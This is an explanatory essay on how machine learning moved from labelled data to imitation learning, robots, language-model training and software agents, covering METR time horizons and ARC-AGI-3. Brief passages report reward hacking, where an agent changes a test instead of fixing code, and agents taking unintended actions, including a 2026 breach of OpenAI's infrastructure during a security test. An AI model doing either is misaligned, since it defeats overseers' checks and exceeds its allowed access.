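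None of these counts include touch. A child who picks up a cup learns its weight and what its far side looks like, and she can drop it to see what happens. She also decides where to look. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) describes an experiment that used head cameras and eye trackers on 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers. The researchers cropped the video around the points where the toddlers looked, and made other versions based on adults' gaze, random points or no gaze at all. They found that the toddlers' gaze helped a network learn about objects. A network trained on a recording can benefit from the child's choices about where to look, but it can't choose a new view to test a prediction.

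Caregivers also influence a child's data by choosing the rooms, toys and books she sees and by naming what she points at. Unlike a frozen network, she chooses her own actions and never stops learning, but evolution gave her many of her goals. A machine could learn as independently as a child does and still depend on teachers.

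## 2010 to 2026: From seeing to acting in cars and robots

A program that predicts very accurately what a skilled person would do can still perform the task badly, because its mistakes change what its cameras show next and may lead it into situations its training examples never covered. This problem is a better reason to doubt that recognition leads to autonomous machines than the shortage of labels is, because it applies however the program learned. Engineers have found ways to reduce it. Driverless cars now provide hundreds of thousands of rides a week, though robots with hands are much further behind.

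### How small mistakes add up

The motorised garden camera learned to follow Rex from an afternoon of joystick recordings. The person using the joystick kept the dog near the middle of the picture, so almost every training picture shows him there. If the program turns a little too far and Rex ends up at the edge of the frame, it has few examples of how to recover. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong too, and the camera soon loses sight of him.

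Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the program's average error rate in the situations the expert met, let T be the number of steps, and count each wrong step as a cost of 1. The expected total cost J then obeys

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

For an expert who makes no mistakes, with ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100 expected errors, or one at every step. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be Tε = 1.

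The worst case is possible. A program might always get the first step wrong but get the other 99 right from the positions the expert reached. Its error rate on the expert's recordings would be 1 per cent, but if it can't recover from the first mistake, it gets all 100 steps wrong when it runs on its own. A less contrived program has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step and never recovers after the first one. It goes wrong at some point in 63 per cent of runs and averages about 37 wrong steps across all runs. Both programs would score 99 per cent on a test set of expert recordings, so the usual way of checking a recogniser would miss the problem.

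### Asking the expert again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy named DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". For the garden camera, it would work like this:

1. Train the program on the joystick recordings.
2. Let the program steer, and save the pictures it gets.
3. Have the person mark which way they would have turned in each of those pictures.
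4. Add these examples to the old ones, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After a few rounds the training set includes pictures of Rex at the edge of the frame, each with the right correction. With enough rounds, and leaving out a constant, the guarantee becomes

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in situations that the program's successive versions reached, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake affects only the step it happens on, u is 1 and the expected cost in the example returns to about 1. If a mistake can't be undone, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

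Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It did better than earlier methods in both. But DAgger needs more answers from the expert, and it requires letting a half-trained program take control, which is dangerous on a real road.

### Driverless cars

Engineers have traditionally divided the work of a driverless car into perception, prediction and planning. The perception system finds other road users with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. People label much of its training data by drawing boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians. In 2019 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, released a research dataset with about 12 million three-dimensional boxes for 1,150 recordings of 20 seconds each, or more than 500 boxes per second of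 driving.

Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Its training targets take almost no extra work to collect, because a recording of a cyclist also shows where she was five seconds later. Planning then compares possible paths using a score that engineers design. For example, they might assign a penalty of 1 to each second of delay and 10,000 to a collision. If passing a wobbling cyclist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collision, its expected penalty is 10. Waiting behind her for four seconds has a penalty of 4, so the car waits.

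In 2018, three Waymo researchers, including Krizhevsky, who had worked on the 2012 ImageNet network, tried to train a network to handle the planning stage by imitating human drivers. They found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough. They improved the results by moving the recorded car off its path in some examples and training the network to return, and by adding artificial collisions and penalizing the network for causing them. Training the network to return to the path resembles DAgger, except that a program works out the correction and no car has to go off course.

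Waymo now operates in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to The Last Driver License Holder's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). Stumpf reports a fleet of roughly 4,000 cars in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

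Waymo's researchers compared crash rates over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in this result, but small faults in the comparison couldn't explain such a large gap. The distance is too short to show much about deaths. American drivers have about 1.3 fatalities per 100 million miles, so even they would be expected to have fewer than one over 56.7 million.

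The cars mostly avoid unfamiliar places. Waymo maps streets in detail before it offers rides on them, and it expands one area at a time. In October it added nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). If a car meets something confusing on a mapped street, such as a badly marked road closure, it can request advice from a remote worker. Even so, a car crossing a city makes thousands of decisions without a person directing each one, using networks that engineers trained beforehand. The third expectation, that a machine must learn independently before it can act independently, is therefore wrong for driving within a mapped area.

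### Robots that copy people

A household robot can't rely on a map of every kitchen, and it has to touch things, which a car is designed to avoid. Many developers now use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces motor commands. The network usually starts as a model pre-trained on text and pictures, which developers then train on demonstrations.

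In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that somebody operates the robot by remote control while it does the task hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the recordings. The roboticist had thought that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but robots from the American company Physical Intelligence did both with only cameras after enough demonstrations.

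Google DeepMind adds a second model for longer jobs. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a planning model monitors the room, breaks the job into steps, passes each step to the action model and tracks whether it worked. The jobs last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, so small errors can compound. If the planner detects that a can has fallen over and has the robot pick it up again, the robot loses a few seconds instead of failing the whole job. Such recoveries keep u small in the DAgger formula.

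The success rates that humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives for the July 2026 version vary a great deal:

| Task | Robot's hand | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Handling a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |
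| Precise insertion | Two-finger gripper | 89.6% |
| Sorting varied tools into kits | Two-finger gripper | 78.9% |
| General picking and placing | Two-finger gripper | 74.2% |

Screwing a bulb in is probably harder than taking it out because the threads have to line up first. A robot that fails at this nearly two-thirds of the time may still have recognised the bulb and the socket correctly.

A smaller version of the model can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of adaptation, typically using fewer than 200 examples. This still takes human work, but much less than starting from scratch.

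### Predicting the result of a movement

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, needs no demonstrations of the particular task. Its first network trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting descriptions of hidden parts of each clip. The researchers then froze that network and trained a second one on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Given a description of the current picture and a movement of the arm, the second network predicts the description of the next picture. People operated the robots in the recordings, but nobody had to label which task the robot was doing or whether it succeeded.

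To use the system, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new position. If z is the description of what the camera shows now, P the prediction network and z* the description of the goal, the program looks for the movements a that make this distance smallest:

| P(z, a) − z* |

If each description were just two numbers, the goal might be (5, 2). If moving left is predicted to give (3, 2) and moving forward (5, 3), the distances from the goal are 2 and 1, so the arm moves forward. The real program compares the predicted results of many sequences of movements, carries out the first movement of the best one, takes a new picture and plans again. One wrong prediction doesn't have to spoil the rest of the task, because the next plan starts from what actually happened.

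This system is close to the agent LeCun sketched in January 2017, with a simulator learned from video and a critic that measures distance from the goal. The researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up an object and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials with a cup and 65 per cent with a box. It was sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions to find one that worked. They also had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the cup in the gripper, and the system took about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

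### Learning from the robot's own attempts

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described a way for robots to improve on their demonstrations. The robot first learns a task by imitation and then tries it repeatedly. A person can take over when an attempt is going wrong, which provides corrections much as DAgger does. Someone also marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these records to estimate how much longer the task will take from any situation.

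Suppose the program estimates that 40 seconds remain before a movement that lasts 2 seconds, and that 30 remain afterwards. The expected estimate was 38, so the movement saved 8 seconds and the program marks it as good. If the estimate had risen to 45, the movement would have lost 7 seconds and been marked as bad. The robot's main network then trains on both good and bad movements, with each movement's mark included in the input. When the robot is in use, the program always sets the mark to good.

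On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry for over two hours in a home that was new to it. Like the Atari program, these robots learned partly from reward, but they needed hundreds of attempts instead of millions because they had already learned from demonstrations. This partly answers the objection that robots can't practise as fast as chess programs. People still chose the tasks, judged the attempts and decided when to retrain.

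### Robots in late 2026

On 10 November, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's next action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the company tested it on more than 200 tasks and found it 20 to 30 per cent faster than earlier models. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers with a 96 per cent success rate. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, also helps developers by turning real scenes into simulated training data and analysing failures.

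The trial is a proof of concept, and Google did not publish the number of attempts or how long they took, as noted in 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. It is also unclear what counts as one success. If the figure is for single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would place ten in a row correctly only about 66 per cent of the time. A production line is also a favourable setting for a robot, because the brackets and bins change little from day to day.

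General-purpose language models can now control robots too, usually by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. People supplied the goals, the simulator and the robot's controls, but no demonstrations of these tasks.

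OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra always succeeded at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts, all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Astra must therefore have succeeded at least 70 per cent of the time on the other eight tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the second expectation, that each new task requires new data and new engineering, though five practice episodes are still some preparation.

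How well a language model can operate a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A model can also recognise an object correctly and still fail to handle it. In an October simulation test described in 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model identified a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it. Once it was also told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. All four language models in that test did worse than a specialised robot model at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

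A month later, newer language models held the first two places in an index by the evaluation firm Playground, ahead of every specialised robot model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) suggests that laboratories are now fine-tuning language models for robots, since the leaders do much better than their coding ability would predict. But on one benchmark's hardest tasks with real robots, the top language model finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten within a year if progress since September continued, but only about a quarter at the average pace of the past two years. Three months is a short period from which to predict a year, so the range is more informative than either figure.

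## 2018 to 2026: From predicting text to acting on a computer

The language models that can now operate robots began as networks trained to predict the next word. Dubhashi and Lappin did not discuss training on next-word prediction in 2017, but it led to the most capable agents of 2026. From 2018 on, developers trained ever larger networks this way, then used human answers, human preferences and automatic tests to turn them into assistants and later into agents. The best agents can finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, although their parameters stay fixed while they work.

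### The next word as the target

A language model receives text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a passage of T tokens w₁ to w_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The loss is again cross-entropy, with the writer's next word in place of a category. After "The dog chased the", a model might give "ball" a probability of 0.4 and "cat" 0.3. If the writer's next word was "ball", the loss for that word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The full sentence, "The dog chased the ball across the lawn", provides seven training examples, one for each word after the first, without anyone having to prepare them.

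Predicting a word well can require the kind of common sense LeCun illustrated with a trophy and a suitcase. After "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too large, so she bought a bigger", a good model should expect "suitcase" rather than "trophy". It turned out to be easier to start learning this common sense from text than from video.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. A user could type three English sentences with their French translations, add a fourth in English, and get its translation without training the model further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) calls this use of examples in the input prompting. The same network could also summarise articles and answer questions. The second expectation was that skill stays narrow. GPT-3 is stronger evidence against it than CLIP's ability to name new categories, because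 GPT-3's tasks had much less in common.

People wrote all the text used in pre-training, so pre-training resembles imitation learning from millions of unwitting demonstrators. Because nobody had to label the text, developers no longer had to pay for each training target, but the models still learned mostly from what people knew and chose to write down.

### Labels return in small numbers

A model trained only to continue text may not do what a user wants. It might respond to "How do I teach a dog to drop a ball?" with another question about dogs, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI dealt with this by fine-tuning GPT-3 in three stages, and called the result InstructGPT.

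The first stage was ordinary supervised learning, on good answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. For the second, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs in which one answer is better than the other. OpenAI used such pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Its loss for a pair is

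−ln σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

In the third stage, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting far from its fine-tuned version. Without the penalty, it might have learned to produce strange answers that scored well only because the reward model had not been trained on anything like them, which is another case of distribution shift.

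The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The smaller model's training on a few tens of thousands of prompts mostly taught it which of its existing abilities to use when somebody asks a question, since so few prompts can't have taught it English or much about dogs. The labels seem to have done a similar job here as in SimCLR, which needed only a few to name the categories it had already separated.

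Human preferences are an imperfect training target, because a contractor may like a confident but wrong answer, and few contractors can check a long proof or find a subtle fault in a program.

### Rewards from answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming offer a way around this, because software can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models trained this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, explains that the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on worked examples. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the right format.

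The method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i gets the reward rᵢ, its relative advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose four attempts at a problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes each token in the first and fourth attempts a little more probable in its context, and each token in the second and third a little less. If three attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of +0.58 and the failure would have −1.73. If all four had succeeded or all had failed, there would be no difference in scores to learn from, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

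The reward doesn't indicate which steps in an attempt were good, so a lucky guess gets as much credit as a sound argument. But over many thousands of problems, useful habits such as checking a result appear more often in the successful attempts, and training makes them more common.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Like AlphaGo Zero, it improved by practice, without human solutions to copy. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch, R1-Zero began with a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including a good deal of mathematics.

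*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore returned to training on examples for its second model, R1. It started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, and had the resulting model produce many candidate solutions. It combined the best of these with material on other subjects to make about 800,000 examples for another round of supervised learning. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards based on human preferences. Most of the reasoning examples among the 800,000 came from the model itself. Speech developers now similarly train recognisers on transcripts from other recognisers.

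This kind of training works best on tasks whose results can be checked. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. For example, it is hard to write an automatic test for whether a research question is worth asking, and finding out may take years.

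### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A language model on its own produces only text. To make it an agent, developers connect it to a second piece of software, called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and manages its interaction with the computer. Suppose Rex's owner asks an agent to find out why the videos on her website have stopped loading:

1. The scaffold gives the model her request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command.
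2. The model writes a request to read the site's error log.
3. The scaffold reads the log and adds the contents to the model's input. They include a message that a folder is missing.
4. The model writes a command to restore the folder, and then another to load the page again.
5. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on time or text.

At every step the model continues the text so far, as it did in pre-training. That text now includes the results of its earlier actions, so the model and scaffold together observe, act and observe the result, as the garden camera does. Nobody has to approve each command unless the developers require it.

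*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a single interface through which agents can attempt visual puzzles, mazes and practical command-line tasks. In the command-line tasks, programs can keep running between the agent's actions, so the situation may change while the model is deciding what to do. The paper treats a puzzle without its picture as a different environment, even though the underlying task is the same. Each score, including those below, therefore applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold and environment.

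Errors can compound in this loop, as they do for a program that steers a car. But a computer often reports a mistake immediately, and the agent can usually try something else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of agents' progress to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use.

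### Tasks that take people a week

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure of how difficult a task an agent can handle. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert takes. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in less than two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

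METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, an agent would succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. The curve doesn't show that success varies a lot between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

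In early 2025 the leading models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which use longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times if it doubled every seven months.

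The exact horizons are much less certain than the direction. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks to 228. Of these, 31 take eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. The new set has longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too.

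*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by no more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested.

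Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether the time a task takes people tracks its difficulty for AI. In data on 26 models, tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend harder to interpret, but it doesn't make the recent part less impressive, because difficulty rose steadily with human time beyond half an hour.

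A more serious problem is that METR's usual tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They have clear instructions and a result that software can score, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or its earlier decisions. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

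*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They were good at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). These figures suggest that an agent's 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's real research work would be a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

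Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap when agents must succeed 80 per cent of the time. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as high. The extrapolated estimates come from a general index of AI capabilities, not from testing the same models on METR's tasks. An 80 per cent threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80 per cent of the time. Naam is probably right that METR's chart overstates how much ordinary work agents can take over, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

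Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent can fall short of that standard and still do long stretches of useful work without direction. Such work is what matters for the third expectation, that independent action must wait for independent learning.

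### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of interactive puzzle games in which each action changes what is on the screen. Unlike METR's tasks, the games come without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. Before the launch, ARC Prize, which organises the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public whom it had not chosen for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026.

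By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent, and in September GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. The table gives scores for Astra and three later models from the leaderboard of ARC Prize:

| Model | Date (2026) | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November | 99.09% |
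| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 100% |

Scores depend heavily on which of two set-ups a model uses, and the set-ups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard one, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it decides to write. An adapted set-up uses the memory features that a company built for its own model. Astra's features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Models aren't told how the games work in either set-up. The leaderboard doesn't show which set-up produced each score, but its figure for GPT-6 Astra almost matches the 99.9 per cent that Astra reached in the adapted one.

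Memory made far more difference than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted set-up even at its lowest reasoning setting, but 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up at its highest. Astra could apparently usually work out a game, but often failed to retain what it had worked out. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should manage with the standard set-up. But human players, unlike Astra in that set-up, could remember more than their notes between moves, so the adapted set-up is arguably the closer comparison with people.

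Whether an adapted set-up is fair also depends on what it contains. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects software that is made to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

Astra also needed little practice, whereas DeepMind's Atari network had trained on each game for hundreds of hours. In the adapted set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency. Astra wrote itself short notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which recorded a plan for moving parts of a puzzle. Its parameters didn't change during play, so anything it learned about a game was held in its notes and working memory.

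Success at static puzzles doesn't guarantee success at these games. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, where a program infers a rule from fixed examples, but only 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Brooks's warning against inferring general competence from one performance applies well to that model, but less well to Astra, which does well on both.

The games are still small, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal set by its designers. Developers have also had since March to train models on similar games, which would make the test more familiar than it was at first. Even so, a score near 100 per cent on games whose aim the agent must discover is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can act only in situations somebody has prepared them for.

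### What people still provide

Reinforcement learning removed the need for a worked answer to every problem, but somebody has to write the problems, decide what counts as success and build a practice environment where an agent can try things safely and start again. The check for success needs particular care, because an agent may find a way to earn the reward without doing the job, for example by changing a test instead of fixing the program. METR looks for this in its evaluations, first with software and then with several human reviewers.

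Good tasks are expensive to make, and longer ones cost more. Timing one person on each of METR's 31 longest tasks from January would take at least 248 hours, and METR prefers several people per task. Developers also buy demonstrations and grading from doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists. Mercor, a company that recruits them, said in October 2025 that it was paying such experts more than $1.5 million a day. Their work takes more expertise than checking on Mechanical Turk whether a picture shows a Burmese cat, but both are human work used in training.

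Agents might eventually do much of this work. METR tested this by asking models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. But Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There were few tasks of this kind, so the results give little idea of how soon models will write good tests for themselves.

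People also choose what the agents work on. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. According to Udinmwen, some OpenAI researchers nevertheless delegate a great deal, spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

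Human control over training did not guarantee control over behaviour, so a machine that cannot learn independently is not necessarily passive. In 2026, agents took consequential actions that their developers had not intended, including a July breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure during a security test. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to the company's report on the breach.

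## 2025 to 2026: The dispute over machines that stop learning once trained

In January 2017 LeCun saw the reliance on labels as the next problem for researchers. By 2026 they had largely solved it for speech and pictures, but LeCun still thought machines learned far less independently than animals do. With Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik, he now objected that engineers still collect and filter a model's data, write a loss or reward for each stage of training, set the order of the stages, and end the training before release.

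Other researchers doubt that the inability to learn after training matters as much as it seems to. Agents with fixed parameters can already finish software tasks that take a person a week, and AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors.

### A design that would manage its own training

Dupoux and colleagues think current models lack three abilities that animals have: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. A toddler with a new toy may bang it about, watch another child use it and then follow a parent's instructions. A language model is trained first to predict huge amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, and it can't return to the first stage to fill a gap in its knowledge.

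Their proposed design would work roughly as follows if it controlled the camera in Rex's garden:

1. System A learns by observation. It predicts what the camera will record next, and in the process forms descriptions of the dog, the lawn and the shed.
2. System B learns by action. It turns the camera and finds out by trial and error which turns bring reward. System A's descriptions are simpler to work with than raw pixels, and its predictions let System B compare turns before making one.
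3. System M, the controller, receives only a few summary numbers, such as the size of the prediction errors, and decides which parts to connect. If System A keeps failing to predict where Rex will come out from behind the shed, System M can have System B point the camera there. At night it could disconnect the camera and motor and replay stored recordings, much as sleeping animals replay the day's events.
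4. An outer optimisation, modelled on evolution, sets up the other three. A set of numbers φ, like a genome, determines how Systems A and B start and how System M works for the agent's whole life.

During that life, each learning step has the form

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

At the end of each life, a formula L scores the whole sequence from A₀ and B₀ to the final versions. The outer optimisation then adjusts φ to improve the score and starts another life. People would write only L and the simulated environments.

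Dupoux and colleagues present this proposal as a conceptual sketch. V-JEPA 2 already plans movements with predictions learned from video, but its developers decided when each part would train. The outer optimisation would also take a great deal of computation, because each life produces a single score and the method would need millions of lives. If each life took an hour on one machine, a million would take about 114 years of machine time.

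Dupoux and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous learning across many subjects is "probably decades away". They don't base this estimate on a calculation, and a different design might achieve such learning sooner. They also warn that a machine with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended goals, so people may need ways to audit System M and intervene in it.

### How to recognise an independent learner

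Dupoux and colleagues suggest testing a finished system by counting how many attempts it needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language, and comparing the results with people's. Kalaitzidis (2026) objects in *The Evaluation Trap* that these tests measure only the outcome. A program with enough earlier training on similar games might learn a new one quickly without choosing its own data or managing its own learning.

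The results on ARC-AGI-3 support this objection. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did and would probably do well on the first test, although its parameters stayed fixed and people had organised all its training.

Kalaitzidis would interfere with the learning process instead. For example, a tester could disrupt the feedback and check whether the machine stops improving, or compare the data it selects with a schedule imposed from outside. These tests are more informative, but the first would not settle the case of Astra either. Astra works out the rules from how the screen responds to its actions, so it would presumably stop improving if the screen stopped responding. The test can distinguish adapting from relying on earlier training, but it cannot show whether the adaptation is in the parameters or in written notes.

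Kalaitzidis also argues that some theories of learning cited in the proposal rule out a self-contained learner, since they treat competence as existing only in a particular setting. This objection seems too demanding, because engineers can borrow an idea from psychology without accepting the whole theory behind it.

Whether notes count as learning depends partly on how learning is defined. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) count as learning any change in behaviour that comes from experience, including changes that last only as long as the model's current input. By that definition, today's agents learn a good deal while they work. Dupoux and colleagues use the word for more lasting changes, and regard prompting as adaptation that the user has to do.

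### Learning from what happens

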